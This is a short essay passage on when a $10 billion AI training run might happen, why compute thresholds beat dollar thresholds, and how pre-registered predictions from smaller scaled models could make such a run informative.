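The wait for a $10 billion training run could be long. In early 2026, the largest runs were estimated to cost $100 million to $1 billion. If training compute grows fivefold a year while each dollar buys 1.5 times as much, the cost of the largest run grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $10 billion in just under two years from a starting point of $1 billion, or just under four from $100 million. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the result would come too late to guide the most important decisions.

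Dollars are also a poor unit for the threshold. *Что будет после AGI* (2026) puts the yearly improvement in training algorithms at three- to sixfold. Combined with cheaper compute, this would give a $10 billion run 20 to 81 times as much effective compute if it were delayed by two years. A threshold in arithmetic operations would be more stable, with algorithmic gains reported separately.

A single run, however large, can't show a trend. If it disappointed, observers would argue, as they did about GPT-4.5, over whether the method, the data or the engineering was to blame. The developer should first train smaller models by the same recipe, at perhaps a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the compute, and publish a prediction of the largest model's results before training it. If the loss then fell as predicted but scores on the held-out tasks didn't rise, poor engineering would be an unlikely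 explanation. If the loss itself missed the prediction, the developer would need to check the data and the training run before anyone blamed the architecture.
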